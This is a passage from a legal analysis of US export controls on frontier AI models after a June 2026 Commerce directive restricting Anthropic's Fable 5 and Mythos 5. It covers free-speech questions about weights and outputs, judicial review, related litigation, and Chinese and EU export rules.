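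The State Department settled in 2018 and gave Defense Distributed permission to publish. Judge Lasnik (2019), in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State*, vacated that permission as unlawful and noted that the settlement gave no reason for the department's change of position. The Commerce Department then took over control of most of the files. Judge Pitman (2023), in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, dismissed the company's remaining claims against the State Department, partly because it no longer regulated the files. After about a decade of litigation, no court had decided whether the export controls violated the First Amendment.

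A case about code for printing guns may answer part of the question. New Jersey made it a crime to give such code to anyone in the state who was not a registered or licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed sued, and lost in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code" that nobody uses or means to use expressively. A judge has to consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and how and why they use it. The company had not said enough about its files for the court to do this, and had turned down a chance to add details.

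Krause rejected the idea that something is speech merely because it can convey information. Robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob a bank, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. That seems right for companies that can show an expressive use, but the ruling also requires them to prove that use before the government has to justify a restriction.

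In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), ask the Supreme Court to take the case. They say the ruling conflicts with *Junger*, in which the court first found that the code was speech and only then considered what it did. New Jersey opposed the petition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026), and the justices had not acted on it as of early December. If the justices agree with the company, a developer who publishes weights will find it easier to get a court to examine a restriction.

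### TikTok and national security

In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that barred American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner gave up control of the US service. About 170 million Americans used the app. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to stop the Chinese government from collecting users' personal data, a reason unrelated to what people said on TikTok.

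The justices gave substantial respect to the government's predictions about national security. Officials had reasonable grounds to think that China might take the data, so the justices did not require proof that it already had. The ruling still stands, although President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing the law while the parties negotiated over the app's ownership.

Commerce could use the decision to argue that even a complete ban on a popular service can survive, and that officials may act on a risk before the harm occurs. But the Court was reviewing an act of Congress, backed by a long record, about an app that a foreign adversary could control, and it stressed that its ruling was narrow. By contrast, the June 2026 letter came from one official, contained no technical findings and went to an American company. The decision leaves open how far a judge should defer to that kind of judgement,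 and it does not address whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

### Publishing open weights

A licence requirement for publishing weights would closely resemble the rules in *Bernstein*. Foreigners can access anything on an open website, so an export rule would also stop a developer from publishing to other Americans.

In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how lawmakers could restrict dangerous AI without losing in court, Mark and Scher write that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Weights resemble object code in that people use them to run a program, not to read. But researchers publish weights so that others can check their results and study how a model works, which is at least close to the scientific exchange that persuaded the judges in *Bernstein*.

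Under Krause's approach, the answer could differ for two developers who post similar files. A university group that releases a small model with a paper about its inner workings could show an expressive purpose. A company that releases a model so that customers can run a chatbot more cheaply would have a harder time showing one.

If weights are speech, the government would want to show that the danger is extreme. Fletcher noted an exception for publications that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. The damage from open weights might be "irreparable", since nobody can recall the copies. It is much harder to show that releasing them would "surely" cause "immediate" damage, because someone still has to download the model and decide to misuse it.

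Commerce usually exempts published material from export controls, but it makes an exception for certain gun-making files posted online in a form that a machine can use directly. It could try to write a similar exception for weights above some level of danger. The company in the New Jersey case says its files only store information and cannot run by themselves, and a developer could say the same about model weights.

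### Offering a hosted model

Anthropic doesn't publish Fable 5's weights, so a challenge to the June directive would depend mostly on the model's answers. These look much more like speech than weights do, since many are ordinary prose, but it is less clear whose speech they are. Mark and Scher think the law will not treat a model as a speaker with its own rights, but that it probably protects what people create with one. Anthropic could also claim the answers as partly its own speech, because it trains the model to respond in some ways and not others. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a website can express itself by choosing and arranging other people's posts. Anthropic's connection to the answers is looser, because it chooses how the model will generally behave without knowing what a particular answer will say.

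Courts may also consider how a model's output is used. Krause describes earlier decisions in which a program's output to its user counted as speech only if it engaged the user's mind, rather than just giving a signal to follow. Suppose one customer asks Fable 5 how a firewall works and reads the explanation, while another connects it to software that carries out its commands on a network without anyone reading them. The June directive covered both uses, although the explanation has a good claim to protection and the commands seem more like part of a machine.

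If the answers are speech, the directive badly fails the test from the film case. Lutnick's letter had no end date. Anthropic had to apply for permission, which BIS would have presumed it should refuse, and the government did not have to go to court. Congress has also exempted decisions under ECRA from much of the usual judicial review. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for access to models could survive if it had proper procedural safeguards, but Lutnick's private letter to one company had almost none.

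The government could reply that export controls are a general law, like a building-permit rule that a city may apply to a newspaper's printing plant. Judge Nelson accepted a version of this argument in his dissent in *Bernstein*, because the rules covered encryption hardware as well as software. The argument is less convincing for a letter that named two chatbots.

Anthropic might not have to show that its model is speech, because the First Amendment also forbids the government from punishing a company for what it has said. EFF recounts that a court temporarily blocked the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic earlier in 2026, and argues that the sanctions were retaliation for the company's public stand on military uses of its models. A similar claim against the June directive would be harder to prove. Officials could point to the bypass Amazon had found, and EFF itself left open whether the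 export controls were a punishment or a misguided security measure.

### A user's interest in the answers

Most of the people the directive named could not bring a free-speech claim. The Supreme Court has said that foreign citizens abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution, so the developer in Toronto would probably lose. But the provider can still object. Fletcher wrote that the case concerned Bernstein's right to speak, not foreigners' right to listen, and that losing a foreign audience still burdens an American speaker.

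People inside the United States have their own interest in receiving information. In 1965, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A foreign student in Ohio could rely on that principle, and so could a US citizen in Paris, since citizens keep their constitutional rights abroad.

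Americans in the United States are a harder case, because Lutnick did not forbid Anthropic from serving them. The government would say that their loss of Fable 5 was a side effect. An American customer could answer that officials knew, or should have known, about that effect when they ordered immediate compliance.

Users also write with these models. A novelist who lost Fable 5 could still use an older model or write without one, and a judge applying intermediate scrutiny might find those alternatives adequate. The *Bernstein* court took a stricter view for prior restraints. Fletcher observed that although Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations, this would not justify government review of economics papers that contain them.

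### What a model does and what it says

Commerce's best defence is that it wanted to control what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do, regardless of any opinion they might express. In *Bernstein*, the National Security Agency likewise recommended controlling encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does". Nelson found this persuasive because most people who want encryption software want to keep their messages secret, not to discuss the code.

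Later courts have often agreed. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because Congress was concerned only with the program's ability to unlock them. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., where Legion later sued, refused for similar reasons to block the same law. This reasoning applies well to a model that can break into a company's network by itself, because the result of the attack doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the model's output.

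The defence is weaker when the dangerous function is to give someone information. An explanation of how to exploit a flaw is harmful because a person may read it and act on it, as they might with a book. A language model also mixes words and functions more thoroughly than a DVD program does, because people operate it in plain English and it often replies the same way. In 1999, Fletcher wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech in order to control its "functional" side.

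Lutnick's letter also covered harmless requests. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to explain why it couldn't restrict only help with hacking. It could say that Anthropic's filters had recently failed to separate such help from harmless requests, and the TikTok decision would help its case because the Court accepted a ban on an entire service. But the Court first examined why narrower measures would not protect users' data, and TikTok's owner could avoid the ban by meeting a condition in the statute, while Lutnick's letter set no condition that would have ended the restriction.

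A free-speech challenge to an order like the one in June would have strong arguments about procedure and breadth, but it is uncertain whether the First Amendment applies. The government could improve its position considerably by restricting only specific offensive abilities, setting a deadline and letting a court review the evidence.

### The Berman Amendment

Officials might have used another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but Congress has written a free-speech limit into it. IEEPA, the basis for most US sanctions, lets the President restrict many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. It is broader than ECRA in some ways, because it covers financial transactions and property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. Under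 IEEPA, the government might not have to argue that answering a question exports a model.

In 1988, however, Congress adopted the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" in any format, such as books, films and artworks. In 2020, Commerce used IEEPA to try to ban TikTok, and two federal judges blocked the ban partly because the videos people share on the app are informational materials. Congress later avoided this restriction by passing the separate law that the Supreme Court upheld.

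IEEPA would have been an awkward choice in June for other reasons. Harvard Law Review found that an existing emergency order on communications technology was designed for imports from foreign adversaries, not exports by an American company. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

The Berman Amendment limits only the powers that IEEPA grants, so it doesn't directly bind Commerce when the department acts under ECRA. Congress also made an exception for materials the government already controlled for national-security reasons under an older export law. Congress seems to have wanted to protect books and films without opening a gap in export controls.

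Legion LegalTech nevertheless used the amendment in its lawsuit. According to Harvard Law Review, it argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials. MLex reports that it also accused the government of exceeding its authority under both IEEPA and ECRA. Lutnick's letter did not rely on IEEPA, but he did cite section 4817, which contains the same protection, so the informational-materials argument makes more sense against that section.

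The Treasury's rules weaken this argument because they protect only material that already exists at the time of the transaction. Someone can sell a finished book to Iran, for example, but can't write one to order for an Iranian client. Fable 5's answers don't exist until a customer asks for them. Legion could reply that the statute contains no such limit, and that since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The model's weights do exist in advance, but Legion never received them. A developer that had already published its weights would have a stronger claim to the amendment's protection than a customer of a hosted model.

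## Who can review such a directive?

Legion dropped its lawsuit before a judge ruled on any of these arguments, and Anthropic negotiated with Commerce instead of joining the case. A developer that gets a similar letter can turn to Commerce, the courts or Congress. Commerce has by far the most power to undo such an order, but it would be reviewing its own decision.

### Asking Commerce to reconsider

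Anthropic's most obvious option was to apply for licences. Commerce reviews ordinary applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments, under rules that generally allow up to 90 days. Disagreements between departments can go through several committees and up to the President. But an application doesn't challenge the letter, because the applicant accepts that it needs a licence. Under the military-intelligence rule, BIS would also have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

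The letter itself needed no such review, according to Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS. Commerce alone could therefore bar all foreigners from using Fable 5, even though four departments would have considered a licence for one customer in Toronto. Commerce can reasonably say that it sometimes has to stop a shipment at short notice, and that the other departments get their say when the company applies for a licence. That assumes the company can realistically apply, and Anthropic would have needed licences for customers whose nationality it did not know.

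A company can also appeal to the Under Secretary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* gives anyone "directly and adversely affected" by the bureau's action 45 days to do so, which in this case meant until 27 July. The company must explain in writing why the action is wrong. It may ask for an informal hearing, but the Under Secretary can refuse one. His decision is final, but he must make it within "a reasonable time" and give written reasons, so an appeal might at least have produced a fuller explanation than Lutnick's letter.

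BIS excludes several kinds of decision from these appeals, such as new regulations and refusals to take a company off the Entity List, but it doesn't exclude is-informed letters. However, the appeal right covers action "taken by BIS", and Lutnick signed the June letter as Secretary of Commerce, so the right may not cover it. Kessler, who reports to Lutnick and later defended the letter to Congress, would have heard the appeal. The order would have stayed in force during the appeal unless Kessler agreed to suspend it.

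Anthropic could ask Commerce to withdraw the letter, and its negotiations in June had that result. No rule sets a deadline for such a request or specifies what a company has to show. Lutnick agreed after 18 days, faster than the Pentagon answered a similar request. Anthropic asked the Defense Department on 17 April to rescind its designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department upheld its own decision about seven weeks later. Anthropic complained that officials should have told it sooner.

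### How Congress limited judicial review

Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. It lets a judge set aside a decision that breaks a statute, skips a required step or is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because officials ignored an important fact. But Congress exempted export controls from most of the APA. *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts functions under ECRA from the APA's rules on public comment, hearings, sanctions and licences, and from its chapter on judicial review.

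The main exception is for civil penalties. Commerce must offer a company a formal hearing before fining it, so a developer would get a hearing only if it defied a letter. Few companies would do that, because they could also face prosecution.

Exporters had similar trouble getting into court under earlier law. Cordell asked in *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979* whether it was time to "open the courthouse doors" to them. But judges have heard claims that officials exceeded their authority under an export statute or violated the Constitution.

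Courts occasionally accept an ultra vires claim, which is a claim that officials exceeded their statutory authority. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out an export penalty because a Commerce official had reversed an administrative judge's decision when the statute allowed him only to affirm, modify or vacate it.

The violation has to be clear for such a challenge to succeed. In 2022 the same court heard a challenge from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. Esquel argued that ECRA did not allow a listing for that reason. The judges refused to block the listing because Esquel had not shown a plain violation of a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called an ultra vires claim essentially a "Hail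 Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. It said such claims are for cases in which an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition.

Most objections to Lutnick's letter don't meet that test. Lawyers disagree about whether answering a question is an export, and the country list in the military-intelligence rule comes from a regulation, not a statute. A challenger would do better to rely on the interagency process that Congress required for emerging technologies, because the statute's wording is mandatory. But Lutnick cited two powers, so the challenger would have to defeat both.

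The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) may help a challenger less than it seems to. The justices told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency. But they based this on section 706 of the APA, which Congress made inapplicable to ECRA. The challenger could reply that judges were interpreting statutes long before the APA, as the justices also pointed out.

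Constitutional claims have a better chance of being heard, because the Supreme Court reads a statute as barring them only if Congress clearly said so. A company can't get the same benefit by relabelling a statutory claim as a constitutional one, because the Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. If a case goes ahead, BIS can show the judge classified evidence without letting the company see it.

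### How judges treated the Pentagon's designation

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Defense Department are the best recent evidence of how judges respond when officials invoke national security against an AI company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company filed two cases in March, as its brief explains (Anthropic, 2026). One went to a trial court in California and the other directly to the D.C. Circuit.

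Anthropic won in California. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) examined the government's evidence in detail. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after two of the three disputed actions. His main fear was that Anthropic could switch off or alter its model Claude during a military operation. The government stopped relying on that argument after Anthropic's executives explained that the company has no access to a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

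Lin also found that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, as the law required. The memorandum came from the wrong official, who was also negotiating with Anthropic over its contract. The day after the designation became final, he told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. She accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but quoted the Supreme Court's warning that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

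The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

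Those two judges ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Katsas was willing to rely on a prediction about what Anthropic might do, while Lin wanted a factual reason to expect it.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, thought Lin had given too little weight to what the military needs from a supplier. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

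On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). Since 2018 the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

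Both courts examined the Pentagon's reasons, but they had powers that a judge reviewing an export letter would lack. Procurement law lets a company petition the D.C. Circuit directly, and Lin relied on the APA for many of her findings. Under ECRA, Anthropic could not use some of the arguments that won in California:

| Anthropic's argument | Result before Judge Lin | Could a company use it against an ECRA letter? |
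|---|---|---|
| Officials retaliated against its speech | Won | Yes |
| It had no notice or chance to respond | Won | Yes |
| It did not fit the statute's definition of a risk | Won | Only if the violation is clear |
| Officials skipped required steps | Won | Only if the step is clearly mandatory |
| The stated reasons were implausible or a pretext | Won | Not by itself, though it can help prove retaliation |
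| The President had no power to give the order | Lost | Yes, but it is hard to win |

Lack of notice might be the most practical ground for challenging a future letter. Nine days before Lin ruled, the D.C. Circuit decided a case about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". According to Lin, the decision means that officials must normally warn a company before they apply such a label, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. Anthropic got tense phone calls on 12 June but said the government never gave it specific details of the security concern.

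Commerce would have some good arguments in response. Officials can act first in an emergency, and Commerce could argue that this was one because anyone with an account could have tried the Fable 5 bypass that night, whereas the Pentagon controlled when it installed a new version of Claude. The Supreme Court has also said for more than a century that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, so a judge might find that Anthropic had lost nothing the Constitution protects. Even if Anthropic won, the court might leave the order in place, as the D.C. Circuit did with Hesai's label when it sent that case back to the Pentagon.

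### Legion's day in court

Legion sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the directive and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, an order blocking enforcement during the case. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). When reporters asked Anthropic about the lawsuit, it referred them to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership".

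Legion first needed standing, which requires an injury that the government caused and a court could remedy. Lutnick's letter bound only Anthropic, so the government might have argued that Anthropic had cut Legion off. Legion answered that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had simply obeyed a command under threat of penalties, as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

Legion's Canadian developers strengthened its case for standing, because the letter directly prohibited Anthropic from serving developers in Canada without a licence. A company with only American staff would have had a weaker claim, since the letter didn't forbid Anthropic to serve it. Legion also said it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex.

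Legion's legal claims were weaker. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the APA, ECRA and IEEPA, and that no export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. Section 4821 would probably have defeated the APA claim, at least for anything Lutnick did under ECRA. Congress did not exempt IEEPA from the APA in the same way, which may be why Legion cited IEEPA. But the government could have replied that Lutnick had not used it.

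Even if Legion had won, most other customers might have gained nothing. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a judge's injunction should generally protect only the people who sued. The justices left open whether a judge can cancel an agency's action for everyone under the APA, but an ECRA case can't rely on the APA. A judge might therefore have allowed Anthropic to serve Legion's developers and left every other foreign user without access.

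Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The law firm Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's published criticism of the 30 June terms was not neutral. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)).

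### Orders that end before a judgment

Federal courts decide only live disputes. Commerce withdrew its licence requirement a week after Legion sued, which left nothing for a judge to block and probably made the case moot. The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, so the withdrawal came before Commerce had to defend the letter in court.

Legion could have tried to keep the case going. A defendant usually can't end a lawsuit just by stopping the conduct being challenged, because it could start again as soon as the case was over. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the no-fly list and said it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue, because that assurance did not rule out the same treatment in future. Lutnick's withdrawal is open to a similar objection, since he reserved the right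 to reimpose the requirement.

Courts also make an exception for disputes that end too soon for a court to decide them but are likely to happen again to the same party. The Supreme Court has treated even two years as too short, so 18 days would easily qualify. Legion would have had more trouble showing that Commerce was likely to restrict another model Legion depended on, or the same one again. Anthropic could more easily have shown that it was likely to face another restriction, but it had just promised to cooperate with the government, and a lawsuit could have endangered that agreement.

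A claim for damages can continue after the order that caused the loss has ended. But nobody can sue the federal government for damages unless Congress has consented, and in the APA Congress consented only to suits for other remedies.

Judges can act quickly in urgent cases. Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after the company sued. At that pace, a lawsuit filed on 12 June would have produced a ruling on 29 June, one day before Commerce withdrew the requirement. Legion sued on 23 June, so it would have waited until 10 July, after the withdrawal. An injunction would have been a provisional judgment about who was likely to win.

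BIS had also withdrawn its 2025 letters on chip-design software and ethane within about two months. If officials keep lifting such restrictions before a court rules, they can use a doubtful power repeatedly, and each company has a strong reason to make a deal rather than challenge that power in court.

### Questions from Congress

Four members of Congress, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their twelve questions covered much of what a judge could have demanded under the APA. They asked which technical evaluations the order was based on and who had prepared them. They also asked when officials had first contacted Anthropic, whether they had given it the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and whether Commerce planned to send similar letters to other developers.

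Among other things, the members asked what criteria Commerce would use to end the restriction, how long that would take and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June, which turned out to be the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5. They also offered to arrange a classified meeting, so secrecy alone would not have been a good reason to refuse to answer.

Individual members of Congress can't force an answer, because only a chamber or one of its committees can issue a subpoena. ECRA does give the chair and the senior minority member of a relevant committee a right to information that Commerce obtains under the act, including licence applications. This right would help less with a letter based on the government's own assessment.

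Kessler addressed some of the same points in July, at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler would not confirm or deny them. He said that CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre, handled risk assessments, but S&P Global's account of the hearing does not describe what CAISI had tested or found before 12 June.

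Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply to everyone. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked whether the government had the authority to make the next developer come forward "voluntarily". Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

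Congress had some leverage, since BIS was asking to increase its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But the hearing showed how little a letter from Congress can achieve. Bill Huizenga, another Republican, complained that BIS had still not acted on an October 2025 request from four committee chairmen, who have far more power than the four members who wrote to Lutnick.

Lutnick restricted Fable 5 by letter, and a month later members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee were still asking for the reasons. If he had amended the regulations instead, section 4821 would have required the President to explain the change in advance to that committee and to the Senate Banking Committee.

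## How do China and the European Union apply export law to AI models?

Four months after the June directive, China also proposed export controls on AI models. Its ministries published criteria for every developer and invited comments. Lutnick had avoided roughly that procedure by writing to Anthropic. The European Union has not put AI models on its control list, but EU law defines an export broadly, and officials can restrict an unlisted item if they are concerned about how a buyer will use it.

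### China's catalogue and the sale of TikTok

China's commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of controlled technologies. The catalogue has one part for technologies that nobody may export and a much longer part for restricted ones, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. To export a restricted technology, a company must first apply for a letter of intent, which the ministries have 30 working days to grant or refuse. The company may not begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer until it has the letter, and it then needs a licence for the signed contract.

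In August 2020 the ministries added several AI technologies to the restricted part, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis, or software that chooses what each user sees. President Trump was then pressing ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business. TikTok's recommendation algorithm fell under the new entry, so ByteDance now needed Beijing's permission to include it in a sale. ByteDance said it would comply, and no sale went through that year. When the American and Chinese governments reached a framework deal in September 2025, a Chinese official said it included licensing the algorithm.

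The entry did not mention TikTok, but its timing left little doubt that the app was the target. Americans kept watching videos picked by the algorithm, because the ministries had restricted the transfer of the technology, not its use.

### Which models the October draft covers

On 16 October 2026 the ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Their *Announcement No. 48* (2026) gave the public until 15 November to comment, and no final version had appeared by early December.

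Rong (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Southern Window, sets out the proposed thresholds. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations,
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

BIS had used the same number of operations in entry 4E091, which it removed about five weeks after China proposed its version. The Chinese parameter test would catch some models that the American entry would have missed. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses a tenth of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes about:

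6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is well below 10^26, but the model would still be restricted because of its size. Unlike a fixed number, the top-ten test would not become outdated. However, a developer might need a licence in March but not in June because competitors had released better models in between. The result would also depend heavily on whose ranking officials used.

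The draft exempts technology that is already in the public domain. Rong explains that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, but the new rules would not restrict it in practice because DeepSeek has published its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so it could not use the exemption. A company that wanted to publish a restricted model would get an automatic licence, according to Caixin's report on the 40 technologies (2026). As under the American rule of 2025, a company could publish its weights more easily than it could send them to one foreign bank.

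Two of China's proposed entries cover the abilities at issue in June. One would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and the other would restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for discovering vulnerabilities. A developer could at least compare its model with these descriptions, though the second would also cover work that defenders need to do.

### Using a Chinese model and moving it abroad

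China's commerce ministry said in a question-and-answer statement carried by CCTV News (2026) that an export occurs when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is therefore an export, though a Chinese company that uses its own overseas cloud may get an automatic licence. Offering the same model through an API, a website or an app does not count as exporting it, and neither does putting a lightweight version on a user's own device.

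A developer in Toronto could therefore keep sending questions to ERNIE 5.0 without a licence. If a Toronto bank wanted the unpublished weights on its own machines, Baidu would have to apply for a licence. The ministry's position resembles BIS's cloud opinions and contradicts Lutnick's letter.

The ministry gave this assurance only for restricted models, not for prohibited technology. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), prohibited technology would include the core technology of models trained on especially sensitive national data. Foreign customers of such a model can't be sure that hosted access would remain lawful.

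Chinese officials had also considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, and discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Reuters had reported those talks in July. The ministry may have exempted hosted access for commercial reasons, since Chinese developers have been winning foreign customers with low prices. If so, it could withdraw the exemption when its interests change.

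China already has a law that could support something like the June directive. Its Export Control Law of 2020 requires a licence for unlisted goods, technology or services if the exporter knows, or officials tell it, that they may endanger national security. Because the law covers services, Chinese officials would not need to argue that answering a question transfers the model. The law also covers unlisted items that may help terrorists or makers of weapons of mass destruction, so the need for a licence can depend on an item's purpose.

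### Registered releases and a blocked takeover

China began requiring registration on 16 October, before the catalogue was final. Companies must register before they sell any of the 40 technologies to a foreign buyer, license them for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must report the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. The commerce ministry can also require registration in other cases by issuing a notice.

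DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered within a week. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, but the Chinese outlet Yicai (2026) wrote that the companies had completed registration procedures. Yicai's wording fits the announcement better, because the ministries asked for information and didn't mention an approval step. Still, the Chinese news agency Cailianshe (2026) reported that MiniMax's registration covered some models it had not yet released, so officials learn about an open-weight release in advance. American export law doesn't require such notice.

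China's clearest action against an AI company in this period used foreign-investment review rather than export law. Manus, which makes AI agents, developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 China's foreign-investment security office prohibited the purchase, and by August the deal had fallen through, according to Rong. The office blocked a change of ownership, so people abroad could still use Manus's agent. Under the October draft, a foreign takeover of a company that owns a listed technology would also raise a question under export law.

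### What the EU counts as an export

The EU's main export-control law is Regulation 2021/821. Its common list, Annex I, uses codes much like the American ones and includes the Wassenaar controls on intrusion-software tools. An update that took effect in November 2025 added quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment, but no entry for general-purpose AI models or their weights. The list also excludes most software and technology in the public domain, so it would not ordinarily cover open weights.

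Article 2 defines an export to include sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU, or "making available in an electronic form" such software or technology to people outside. Germany's export-control office, BAFA, applies this to files on a server. In its view, a company that gives someone in Brazil access to a controlled blueprint has exported it, even if nobody opens the file. BIS takes nearly the opposite position, that potential access is not a release.

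It is unclear whether this wording covers a chatbot. A regulator could argue that Mistral, a French AI company, makes its software available to a customer in Toronto who uses it online. Mistral could reply that the customer receives only the model's output, and that "such software" means software the customer could obtain. BAFA's approach to stored files doesn't resolve this, because a chatbot user can't open the weights. The question has mattered little in practice so far, because exporting an unlisted model normally needs no authorisation.

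The EU has no general deemed-export rule, so a Canadian engineer who works with a controlled design in Paris does not receive an export. However, some technical help to visitors from abroad may need authorisation if it could assist a weapons programme.

### Purpose and national controls in the EU

Under Article 4, a national authority can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs authorisation because of its likely use. The uses covered are weapons of mass destruction, a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that knows of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. This power works much like an is-informed letter, and it could apply to an AI model because dual-use items include unlisted software.

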